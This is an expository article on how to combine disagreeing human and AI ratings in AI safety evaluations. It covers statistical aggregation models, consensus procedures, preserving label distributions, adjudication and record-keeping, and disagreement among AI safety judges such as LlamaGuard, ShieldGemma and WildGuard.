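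But the method can rate someone as unreliable when they are applying a different standard. Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth rate 500 replies. Maya and Tom think a reply should pass if it refers the user to a professional. Ruth also requires it to disclose that it comes from an AI. Of the 500 replies, 200 have both the referral and the disclosure, 200 have only the referral, and 100 have neither. Maya and Tom each misapply their standard to one reply in ten, at random, and Ruth never misapplies hers.

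| | "Safe" replies the rater fails | "Unsafe" replies the rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| Maya or Tom, judged by the majority's labels | 5% | 19% |
| Ruth, judged by the majority's labels | 45% | 1% |
| Maya or Tom, once the figures settle | 10% | 10% |
| Ruth, once the figures settle | 50% | 0% |

The method ends up treating Maya's and Tom's shared standard as the truth. It correctly estimates that each of them departs from that standard in 10 per cent of cases. Ruth made no mistakes by her own standard, but her estimated error rate is 40 per cent.

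Her verdicts therefore have less influence. On 54 replies, Ruth and either Maya or Tom say "fail" while the third rater says "pass". A majority vote would fail these replies, but Dawid and Skene's method passes them. Maya and Tom are equally reliable, so their opposing verdicts cancel out. The method estimates that 80 per cent of replies are safe, so the odds that a reply is safe start at 4 to 1. Ruth fails unsafe replies twice as often as safe ones, so her "fail" only halves the odds, to 2 to 1. This gives each of the 54 replies an estimated 67 per cent chance of being safe.

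This is an improvement if Maya and Tom have the right standard, since 36 of the 54 replies are safe by that standard. If Ruth's standard is the right one, all 54 are unsafe. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so no calculation from the ratings alone can determine which standard is right. The method favours Maya and Tom because it assumes that raters make errors independently, in which case two people would be unlikely to keep making the same ones. But Maya and Tom could also keep agreeing because they share a standard, whether or not it is the right one.

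*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the aim as estimating each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Researchers don't always check this important condition. *DAiSEE* (2016), for example, used the method to produce "ground truth" labels for levels of boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration in people in video clips.

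Some extensions estimate how difficult each item is as well. In one called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, the chance that a rater labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88 per cent of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55 per cent of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. Disagreeing about a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated ability less. But GLAD still assumes that each item has a correct label, so it would treat Ruth's objections as errors on difficult items.

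On a five-point scale, the full version of Dawid and Skene's model also has to estimate 20 numbers for each rater, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample. A simpler version estimates only one number per rater, so it can't distinguish a strict rater from a careless one.

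### Averaging until everyone agrees

Raters could instead decide for themselves how much to trust one another. In the 1970s, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a procedure in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued that a group should reach a rational consensus in this way.

Suppose Rater A gives a reply a 4 and Rater B gives it a 2. A gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and B's 0.2. B gives his own opinion a weight of 0.6 and A's 0.4.

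| Round | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3.25 |
| Limit | 3.33 | 3.33 |

In each round, the gap shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous size. We can find the limit directly by weighting each rater's original score by how much the other rater trusts them:

(0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.4 + 0.2) = 3.33

The result is closer to A's score because A is less willing to move. If A gave B's opinion a weight of only 0.01, the two would converge on 3.95. The procedure therefore favours stubborn people, whether or not their stubbornness is justified.

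The raters converge because of the weights they chose, so their consensus isn't evidence that there is a fact about the reply. If A and B had picked their original scores by rolling dice, they would still have converged on 3.33. The procedure can also fail to produce a consensus. If a panel contains two camps that give each other no weight, each camp may settle on its own score.

Lehrer and Wagner defend repeated averaging by appealing to the respect raters have for each other. If A gives B's opinion some weight and they still disagree after the first round, A seems to have the same reason to move again. Refusing would amount to giving B's opinion no weight, which is inconsistent with the respect A has already shown. On this view, the raters' judgements of each other commit them both to the final score.

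An obvious objection is that A is counting B's opinion twice. B's original 2 has already moved A from 4 to 3.6, and B's new score of 2.8 is only a mixture of that 2 and A's 4. If 0.2 was the right weight for B's opinion, A should stop at 3.6. One version of Lehrer and Wagner's theory allows the weights to change between rounds, because being good at judging replies is different from being good at judging whom to trust. Changing the weights helps if B's revised score contains new information. But the 2.8 adds only that B puts a fair amount of trust in A, which hardly gives A a reason to move further towards B.

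The objection is stronger when two raters have different standards. Each may be using the other's score only to predict what they themselves would decide after more thought. In that case they are estimating different things, so they have no reason to expect the same answer. They may still need to agree on a score to finish the job, but respecting each other's opinions doesn't make 3.33 correct.

### Voting on criteria or on verdicts

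Rubrics often break a verdict into several questions, which creates another problem. Suppose a reply about making a weapon counts as unsafe only if its details are both usable and hard to find elsewhere.

| | Is the detail usable? | Is it hard to find? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Unsafe |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Safe |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | Safe |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Safe |

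Most raters think the detail is usable, and most think it is hard to find. The rubric calls a reply unsafe when both are true, yet most raters think this reply is safe. Each rater's own answers are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that this can happen in courts with several judges, and philosophers now call it the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit later proved that no rule for combining judgements can always give complete and consistent answers if it treats all raters alike and all questions alike.

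If both criteria are factual, voting on them separately uses more of what the raters know. Suppose each rater is right about each criterion 80 per cent of the time, all errors are independent, and each criterion is as likely to hold as not. If raters vote two to one that each criterion holds, the detail is 80 per cent likely to be usable and 80 per cent likely to be hard to find. The reply is then 64 per cent likely to be unsafe, even though most raters said it was safe.

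With the same three raters, voting on each criterion separately would catch about 80 per cent of unsafe replies, compared with 70 per cent for voting on the verdict. But it would also wrongly fail 9 per cent of replies that meet just one of the criteria, compared with 7 per cent.

Taking the majority vote on each question can also pass a conversation that every rater would fail, if a single "yes" is enough to fail it, as it was in Aroyo and colleagues' study. If three raters each say "yes" to a different question, all three think the conversation is unsafe, but the majority says "no" to every question. If the criteria depend on the raters' standards, there may be no fact about which way of counting is correct, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the votes. Otherwise, they could easily pick whichever gave the more convenient answer.

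### Keeping the spread

Some methods try to preserve disagreement. CrowdTruth, which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed, assumes that people may disagree because a rater is careless, an item is ambiguous or the labels are unclear. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives quality scores to raters, items and labels. Raters score highly if they agree with other raters, especially on clear items, and items score highly if high-scoring raters agree about them. Each score depends on the others, so the method starts them all at 1 and recalculates until they settle. The final output for a reply might be that "safe" received 70% of the weighted votes, rather than just the label "safe".

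This prevents a rater from losing much credit over an ambiguous item, but it doesn't protect a consistent minority. In the example of the 500 replies, the first round of calculations gives Maya and Tom quality scores of 0.55 each and Ruth a score of 0.36. If Maya and Tom then pass a reply that Ruth fails, her "fail" counts for about 25 per cent of the weighted vote instead of a third. Dumitrache and colleagues say their figures for agreement between raters can help identify "communities of thought". Evaluators would have to look for these communities before reducing the weight of anyone in a small one.

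A simpler way to preserve the spread is to train an AI model on the distribution of labels. For the panel that scored 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, the training label would be "60 per cent unsafe" instead of "unsafe". *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on labelling, recommends such distributions because majority voting can silence minority perspectives. It also claims that evaluators can get high agreement scores only by eliminating dissenting raters or labels. That claim is too strong, since a clearer rubric can raise agreement without eliminating either.

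Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three models trained on social media posts that three people had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one model on the majority labels, one on the distribution of labels, and one to predict each rater's label and then average the predictions.

| Model trained on | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive posts |
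|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Label distributions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Individual raters | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The last column covers posts on which raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the three models solves the problem. But they measured accuracy against a single label per post, so a model that predicted the minority label in a two-to-one split counted as wrong. A label distribution is meant to show that raters disagreed, not to predict which label won. The fall in confidence is therefore more relevant than the accuracy, and it suggests that keeping the spread of ratings does help.

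They also found some evidence that the splits weren't due to careless reading. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", pairs of raters who disagreed on the label shared about as many highlighted words as pairs who agreed. This is consistent with the raters disagreeing about how bad the words were, although even a hasty reader would probably highlight a slur.

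#### Predicting individual raters

A distribution shows how many people object to a reply, but not who they are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) addressed this by training a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment. In their data, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. A website's owner chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system selects raters from the data who fit. It predicts and averages their scores, repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up, and reports the median verdict.

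The model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 of a point on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. The gain was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the groups each rater belonged to was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information specific to individuals.

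Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to choose juries. The share of non-White members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries reversed the standard model's verdict on about 14 per cent of comments. The choice of jurors may not explain all of those reversals, because the juries' verdicts also came from a different prediction model. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46 per cent of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, and 37 per cent of the time about the rest.

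It isn't clear how well such models can learn a person's standard from a few ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), where people had rated about 20 examples each, giving a model the rater's identity didn't improve its predictions, with an average error of 0.87 without it and 0.88 with it. Adding demographic information reduced the error to 0.77.

The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) asked teams to predict both the distribution of labels and each person's labels, using datasets about irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The three best teams predicted individuals' labels first and built the distributions from those predictions. But on irony, the winning system still got 28.9 per cent of individual judgements wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for a baseline that always gave the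 most frequent label. Examples of a person's earlier ratings improved the winning team's predictions a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference.

None of the competition's datasets was about safety. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a model could represent users whose opinions nobody has collected. Many datasets also contain few of the cases that matter most. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about AI harm, points out that well-known datasets with varied raters didn't systematically look for examples that people would disagree about.

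*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests adding the rules of under-represented groups to a model of the majority's verdicts. The combined model can then flag kinds of replies that one group objects to but the majority overlooks. But the rules in these models can only make a reply look more unsafe, so adding a group's rules works like giving that group a veto. This can help people who think a chatbot says too much, but not those who think it refuses too often.

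### When a decision needs one answer

The strongest practical objection to keeping the spread of ratings is that a company must either release a reply or block it. Gordon and colleagues similarly point out that if a model predicts that 40 per cent of people will call a comment toxic, a moderator still has to decide whether to remove it.

A company can keep the distribution of ratings and still make a decision, by choosing what share of raters must object to block a reply. A majority vote sets this threshold just above 50 per cent, and a veto sets it just above zero. Keeping the distribution lets the company change the threshold later, which it can't do if it stores only the majority's verdict. For example, it can block a reply in a chatbot for teenagers when 10 per cent of raters object, and allow the same reply in a tool for psychiatrists unless half the raters object.

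The threshold is then an explicit policy choice, and its meaning depends on whether there is a fact about the reply being harmful. If there is, the company should first estimate the probability that the reply is harmful, because the share of raters who object isn't that probability. If there isn't, the share shows how many people would find the reply unacceptable by their own standards, and the company has to decide how many is too many. The ratings don't determine that limit, but they can show who it would affect.

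A threshold also needs a large enough panel. With five raters, the share who object can only be a multiple of 20 per cent, so a threshold of 10 per cent gives every rater a veto. If 10 per cent of all potential raters would object to a reply, a random panel of five will contain no objector 59 per cent of the time. With 30 raters, this falls to 4 per cent.

An explicit choice can still be unfair. Someone can fill a jury with people who share their prejudices, or set the threshold so high that a small group's objections never count. Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms could use a jury to avoid taking a position and then blame it for unpopular decisions. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let other people test how different juries would decide. A company that did the same with its threshold would have to defend blocking at 10 per cent instead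 of 50, whereas a company that uses a majority vote applies the 50 per cent threshold without anyone noticing and never has to defend it.

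## Should raters discuss their differences until they agree?

Many evaluators try to remove disagreements between raters before applying any rule for combining the ratings. Usually, raters score every item independently and the researchers calculate how well the scores agree. The raters then discuss the items they disagree about, or a third person rules on them, and the researchers record one gold label for each item.

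*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, is a typical example. In its first two stages, two raters labelled each item and discussed any disagreement. If they couldn't agree, a senior researcher in the science of learning chose the label. In the third stage, three workers labelled each item and the majority decided the label. In 152 of 3,600 cases (4.2 per cent), all three chose different labels, and the senior researcher chose the label in those cases too.

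It matters whether agreement is measured before or after raters discuss their differences. For *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group conversations about chess puzzles, twelve trainees each labelled 34 remarks. Their labels matched the reference labels 65.4 per cent of the time at first, and 92.3 per cent after they had seen the reference labels and revised their own. The researchers warn that the second figure measures how the trainees responded to the reference, not how well they would agree independently. Agreement measured after a discussion has the same problem.

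### What EviSafe's figures show

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tests AI models on questions paired with pictures. For example, a question about combining two household products may be dangerous because of which products the picture shows. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, classifies each reply as a plain answer, an answer with caution, a warning or a refusal. It also scores how well the model identified the source of the risk and the evidence for it.

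To check the judge, two people independently labelled 200 records without knowing which model had replied or what the judge had decided. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and Li and Liu compared the results with the judge's labels.

| What the labels describe | Judge's agreement with the final human labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of reply | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Source of the risk | 88.0% | 0.83 |
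| Evidence | 84.3% | 0.78 |

These figures show that the judge usually gives the labels these two people settled on, but Li and Liu don't report how well the two agreed before the discussion, how many labels changed, or why. The two people might have split on five of the 200 replies or on 70. If they split on 70, another pair could easily have settled on different labels, and the judge might have matched those less well.

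Some safety researchers publish how often raters agreed before their disagreements were resolved, as Tang and colleagues did for their smartphone agents. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three trained experts labelled replies without seeing each other's labels, and all three agreed on 97.88 per cent of the replies before the rest were settled.

The top row of the table also covers a fairly easy judgement, since you can usually tell a warning from a refusal by reading the reply. Whether the model *should* have refused depends on the benchmark's gold labels, which Li and Liu made differently. GPT-5.4 proposed a label for each scenario, a second AI model checked it, and people ruled on conflicts.

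People later reviewed 64 flagged scenarios from a selection of 1,200. They removed 19 and corrected the labels of the other 45. The number of scenarios labelled "safe" rose from 289 to 332, so at least 43 of the 45 corrections must have changed "unsafe" to "safe". The reviewers evidently thought the flagged labels were too strict. Only 23 of the other 1,136 scenarios were spot-checked, so the labels in that group may be too strict as well. But the flagged cases were presumably harder than most, so the rest may be fine.

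### What discussion can mend

Discussion is most useful when one rater has noticed something that the other has missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples independently and then discussed the ones they disagreed about. They reached agreement on nearly all of them, and 69.3 per cent of the changes went in the same direction. The researchers suggest that this happened because contradictions are hard to find. That seems plausible, because a rater who has found a contradiction can point it out to one who missed it.

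Raters may also discover that they weren't looking at quite the same thing. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three sleep technologists to classify 1,920 half-minute segments of recordings by sleep stage. Some disagreements arose because the technologists had set their screens to different scales, which made the same signal look different. Others arose because one technologist went through a recording once, while a colleague went back to the beginning after learning what that patient's signals looked like.

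There is some evidence that discussion makes people more accurate when a question has a correct answer. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which doctors who discussed eye photographs detected substantially more disease than a majority vote did. They also cite an experiment with general-knowledge questions, in which averaging the answers groups had agreed on worked better than averaging individual answers.

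### How discussion can hide disagreement

But raters can also agree because one of them gives way. The two judges from the earlier example, who are each right 80 per cent of the time, were both right on 64 of 100 questions and split on 32. Suppose they discuss those 32 until they agree on every one. If discussion leads them to the correct answer on 24, they end up right on 88 of the 100. If the junior judge always defers to the senior one, they also agree on everything but end up right on only 80, as many as the senior judge would alone.

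The sleep technologists' discussions show how hard it is to tell these apart. They met in person to discuss 30 of the segments on which they had disagreed, with no time limit and the option to declare a segment irresolvable. They agreed unanimously on all 30, so at least one technologist changed a label each time.

| | Kappa with the majority, all 1,920 segments | Kappa with the outcome of discussion, 30 segments |
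|---|---|---|
| Technologist A | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Technologist B | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Technologist C | 0.84 | 0.02 |

Technologist C matched the majority overall about as well as the others did, but C's first labels for the 30 segments matched the final ones little better than chance. C may have made more mistakes on those segments or been the quickest to concede, and the kappas can't distinguish between these explanations.

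The Delphi method tries to prevent people from deferring to rank or personality. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. A facilitator removes irrelevant material and sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts reconsider. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until everyone agrees. The experts never talk to each other directly, so they don't know whether an argument came from the head of the department.

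Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, kept the anonymity and the rounds but let participants talk. They recruited 316 crowd workers to judge whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a place. Workers who disagreed joined groups of three under pseudonyms and exchanged typed comments over two rounds. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". Workers with few disagreements had to label extra texts, so nobody could save work by guessing what others would say. After some people dropped out, 308 groups remained. In 206 of them, two workers disagreed with one, and the other 102 had one against one.

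Groups were less likely to agree when their members wrote similar amounts. The researchers estimate that the odds of agreement were less than a quarter as high when all members wrote equally as when one member wrote almost nothing, although the margin of error is wide. Talkative workers may have kept arguing until the others gave in. Or one person may have been able to settle the easy cases by pointing something out, while everyone kept typing in the hard ones.

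Groups split two against one had about half the odds of agreeing that pairs did. They should have agreed easily if lone dissenters usually gave in to the majority, so this result also counts against explaining agreement simply as a response to pressure. The odds may be lower partly because three people have to end up with the same answer instead of two.

Workers who changed their verdicts said that others had pointed out details they had missed, corrected a false assumption or referred them to the definition. These are good reasons to change a verdict, but someone who gave in to end an argument might well give similar reasons afterwards. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, because the researchers offered a 50-cent bonus, about five minutes' pay, whenever a whole group chose the expert's answer.

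Workers were no less likely to reach agreement about sarcasm than about where people had lived or died, after the researchers controlled for differences such as how many workers called a case subjective. So discussion can bring people to agree on a fairly subjective question as readily as on a more factual one. Agreement between two raters after a discussion is little evidence that the question had a factual answer.

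Requiring agreement may also make people overconfident. Schaekermann and colleagues describe research by Nemeth in which jurors who had to be unanimous changed their assessments more and were more confident in the final verdict. Fatigue is another risk, because a rater with 60 disputes left at the end of the day can finish sooner by conceding them.

Having raters score new items alone is a good way to tell whether a discussion persuaded them or they merely gave in. A rater who accepted a colleague's reason should apply it to the new items, whereas one who gave in will probably return to their old habits. *FactPICO* (2024) did something like this with people who checked plain-language summaries of medical trials. Clearer instructions improved agreement, but the raters still disagreed about some questions, so they discussed them. They then rated 15 new documents independently, and agreed significantly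 better on these than on the whole set of 75 that two people had rated. This suggests that they learned something from the discussion, although practice or easier documents could also explain some of the improvement.

### Finding out why raters disagree

An evaluator can find out why raters disagree instead of pushing them to agree. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes a two-stage procedure. First, expert raters judge each criterion separately, such as whether a reply completed the task and whether it followed the policy, without having to agree. An adjudicator then classifies each disagreement by its source before labelling the item. The source may be a coding mistake, a difference in the information the raters had, a defect in the item such as ambiguous wording, or a conflict over the criteria or the policy itself. Items that nobody can settle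 stay in the collection, marked as ambiguous.

One of Reynolds's test cases shows why this helps. A model refused to reveal a secret code, but repeated the code while explaining its refusal. A rater who asks whether the model obeyed the request will say no, and a rater who asks whether the secret got out will say yes. Both are right, so they have nothing to argue about, and the evaluator only needs to record an answer to each question.

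Once raters have corrected their slips, a similar sorting for the psychiatrists' ratings might look like this:

| Why the raters split | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is unclear | The rubric doesn't say whether a referral can replace a disclaimer | Find out what the rubric should require, and rewrite it |
| Context is missing | One rater imagines a teenager and the other imagines an adult | Describe the user and rate the reply again |
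| They are using different criteria | One scores the risk of harm and the other scores openness about being an AI | Score the two separately |
| They have a standing difference of judgement | They understand the reply and the rubric, but disagree about what an AI owes its users | Choose a standard, or report both |

Disagreements between raters have different remedies, so treating them all the same way wastes effort. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguity, which more context can reduce, from disagreement between people, which may need a more specific task or deliberation. The evaluator has to choose between standards only when a difference of judgement persists.

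However, an adjudicator who classifies a split as "unclear instruction" could make such a choice without noticing. If the person who wrote the rubric always meant to require a disclaimer, they can say so. But if they never considered the question, they have no earlier intention to clarify, and rewriting the rubric means choosing between Rater A's standard and Rater C's.

Reynolds hasn't yet shown that the sorting works. In his pilot study, he wrote the test items and the expected answers, then labelled all 54 replies from three models himself. He plans to have other experts relabel the replies. An obvious test would be to have two adjudicators sort the same disagreements independently. If they often chose different sources, the procedure would only have replaced the raters' disagreement with one between adjudicators.

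Raters' own explanations may not be enough to identify the source of their disagreement. In the crowd workers' more factual task, 49 per cent blamed missing context when asked to anticipate disagreement, but only 24 per cent blamed it after discussion. These weren't exactly the same people or cases, since the first question went only to workers who expected others to disagree. Still, the difference suggests that evaluators should ask raters why they disagree again after they have talked.

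### Rulings as precedents

Suppose Raters A and C still disagree, and someone rules that a reply can't score above 2 unless it explicitly says that it comes from an AI. Every later rater can apply that ruling to other replies, much as later judges can follow a court's decision that a bicycle counts as a vehicle under a park's ban on vehicles.

Suppose 40 of 100 replies refer the user to a professional without disclosing that they come from an AI. Rater A gives those replies a 4, Rater C gives them a 2, and they agree on the other 60. After the ruling, they agree on all 100, but they would have done so if the ruling had gone the other way too. The rise from 60 to 100 shows that the raters can follow the rule, but it is no evidence that the rule is right.

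Evaluators often make rules this way without calling it rule-making. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians discussed passages on which their severity scores differed by more than one point. When a discussion revealed a case that the rubric didn't cover, the researchers updated the rubric.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater labelled 66.7 per cent of items as stigmatising, while two experienced raters labelled 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. Discussion and adjudication led the researchers to revise their guidelines. If the new rater simply had a lower threshold for stigma, the researchers had to choose a threshold, and their choice couldn't show that the experienced raters had been right.

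Consistency is still valuable, and not only for comparing chatbots. A developer can't meet a requirement that changes with the rater, and a written rule is easier to challenge than a rater's unexplained habit.

A rule made for one case can work badly in another. Explicitly disclosing that the chatbot is an AI may be sensible when a user thinks they are talking to a therapist, but it may feel cold to a suicidal user who has already said they know. If the rule includes its reason, a later rater can see when the reason doesn't apply and ask for an exception. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest showing trainees the experts' discussions of difficult sleep recordings, which would teach them the reasons along with the answers.

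A new rule may also change labels that nobody disputed. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two people labelled 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety and disagreed on 489. Two of the researchers then reviewed every post against the guidelines and changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the raters had agreed (23.5 per cent). They would have missed these if they had reviewed only the disagreements. However, one researcher proposed each label and the other checked it, so the second may have accepted the first's labels too readily.

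### Who should make the ruling?

Who should settle a dispute depends on what it is about. If Rater A has missed a sentence, anyone can resolve it by pointing to the sentence. If the raters disagree about how a reply would affect a suicidal patient, an experienced clinician is more likely to be right than a manager. But a clinician's experience doesn't give her the authority to decide how much risk a company should accept, or what it owes people who use its chatbot.

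Many evaluations have one person make all these decisions. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a senior reviewer settled the final safety labels for AI replies in South Asian languages. A senior reviewer may know the policy better and can keep the rulings consistent, but people may mistake the reviewer's choice of standard for an expert finding.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a way to reduce deference to the person in charge. When raters dispute a safety label, the lead adjudicator and an AI model each propose a ruling. Three people who didn't provide the original labels then vote between the two without knowing who wrote which. This makes it harder for them to favour the lead adjudicator or the model, but it doesn't protect against a bad standard that both proposals share.

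The organisation accountable for the evaluation should choose between standards, after hearing from clinicians and people who use the chatbot. Its authority comes from its responsibility for the consequences and doesn't make it more likely to be right. A company that tests its own chatbot has an interest in choosing a standard that the chatbot passes, so an outside body could choose instead, or the company could commit to a standard before seeing any results.

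Reynolds followed the second policy when his three models disagreed about what "the previous instruction" referred to. He had expected them to ask for clarification, but two answered "blue" and one answered "green". He suspected his expected answer was wrong, but left it unchanged until other experts could judge the question without seeing the models' replies.

AI systems already settle some disagreements between raters. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), three AI raters labelled 32,000 items, and 6,438 of these (20.1 per cent) went to AI-assisted adjudication because the raters disagreed seriously. The adjudicator had to follow a fixed rubric and give reasons. This may be an efficient way to apply rules that people have already chosen, but when the rubric doesn't cover a case, the AI's decision creates a new rule that no person has chosen.

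### What to record

Evaluators can check how a dispute was resolved only if they keep a record of the original disagreement. In *Beyond the Keyword*, the final label for the 489 disputed posts matched the first rater's 33.5 per cent of the time, the second rater's 50.1 per cent, and neither rater's 16.4 per cent. The second rater may have been more careful or may just have shared the reviewers' standard, but we can't tell which from the final labels, and nobody recorded the reasons.

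A rater should therefore never overwrite a first score. If Rater C persuades Rater A, Rater A should add a second score and say what changed their mind. For the reply that refers the user to a professional but doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI, the record might be:

| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| First scores | Rater A: 4. Rater C: 2 |
| Reasons | Rater A: it recommends professional help and doesn't claim to be therapy. Rater C: it never says that it is an AI |
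| Source of the split | The rubric doesn't say whether disclosure is necessary, and the raters disagree about whether it should be |
| Scores after discussion | Rater A: 4. Rater C: 2 |
| Ruling | No reply scores above 2 without explicit disclosure, because users may think they have spoken to a therapist |
| Who ruled | The head of the evaluation, after hearing both raters |
| Final label | 2, under this ruling |

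Rater A can apply the rule to later replies while still thinking that this one deserved a 4. If the evaluator later drops the rule, they can see from the record which labels depended on it, and they can still use the first scores.

Keeping such records takes time, but evaluators already collect much of what they need. Li and Liu's reviewers used a tool that saved every corrected scenario in an append-only log. *SITAR* (2026), which concerns errors in speech recognition, reports both raters' label counts from before they resolved any disagreements. Readers can see that the raters agreed on 108 of 120 items and that most of the 12 disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

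Some disputes don't need to be settled. The clinicians who scored stigma revised most of their disputed scores to reach a consensus. In the few cases where they still disagreed, the researchers kept both scores and used the average as the final severity. The average may be no better than any other compromise between two standards, but anyone who dislikes it can go back to the original scores.

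## What should be done when AI judges disagree?

An AI judge is a language model that rates the outputs of another AI system. The evaluator gives the judge an output, some instructions and a list of possible ratings, and the judge returns one of the ratings. Some evaluators use the ratings to filter content, so that a reply rated "unsafe" never reaches the user. Others add them up to estimate how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies.

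Before relying on a judge, an evaluator usually validates it in four steps:

1. Several people rate a sample of outputs.
2. The evaluator combines their ratings into one gold label per output.
3. The AI judge rates the same sample.
4. The evaluator calculates how often the judge's ratings match the gold labels.

This works well when a question has a checkable answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, had Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether chatbots' replies to harmful questions matched reference answers from Wikipedia. On 100 examples, it agreed with human raters 95 to 96 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92. When an AI judge had to decide whether a chatbot had refused, and whether for safety reasons or for lack of information, agreement fell to 85 per cent and kappa to 0.71 to 0.73. Judgements about whether a reply is *harmful* are even harder to check,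 because there is no reference answer to compare the reply with.

### Three judges with three definitions of harm

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested whether chatbots become less safe when they can consult documents. Five models answered 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, and with unrelated documents. Three AI judges then labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The researchers counted a reply as unsafe if at least two judges flagged it.

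Meta's LlamaGuard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66. Google's ShieldGemma agreed less with each of them (0.47 and 0.48). The researchers' overall figure of 0.56 also includes the label for whether a reply was accurate, so it doesn't measure agreement about safety alone.

The judges flagged similar numbers of replies overall, but they flagged different ones.

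| Topic of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |

ShieldGemma checks replies against four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of these is obviously about money, which probably explains why it flagged almost no replies about fraud. The researchers adapted their own topics from the list of hazards that LlamaGuard uses. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the standards that developers built into the judges, similar to how the psychiatrists disagreed about disclaimers because their standards differed.

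These differences also make the same majority rule stricter for some harms than for others. Because ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, a reply about fraud usually counts as unsafe only if both of the other judges flag it. The majority vote counts 13.0 per cent of fraud replies as unsafe, which is lower than the figure for either of those judges alone. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flags a third of replies, and those need only one more flag to count as unsafe.

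Indira Saravanan and Fraser say that average trends remained generally consistent across judges, even though the judges often disagreed about individual replies. That can happen if each judge's errors affect every chatbot equally. For example, if a judge misses half of each chatbot's unsafe replies, it will underestimate how unsafe they all are but still rank them correctly.

The ranking can be wrong if a judge misses one kind of harm. Suppose chatbot X gives 20 unsafe replies about fraud and 5 about weapons, while chatbot Y gives 5 about fraud and 10 about weapons. X gives 25 unsafe replies in total and Y gives 15. A judge that ignores fraud counts 5 for X and 10 for Y, so it wrongly ranks Y as less safe. Evaluators should check whether the judges rank the chatbots the same way for each kind of harm before relying on the average.

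Judges can also disagree when they have the same written standard. In the 2025 study *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, AI models graded compliance with a company's published specification for how its models should behave, and they disagreed over its wording. If a specification said only that a chatbot must "make its limits clear", two AI judges could disagree about disclaimers, as Raters A and C did.

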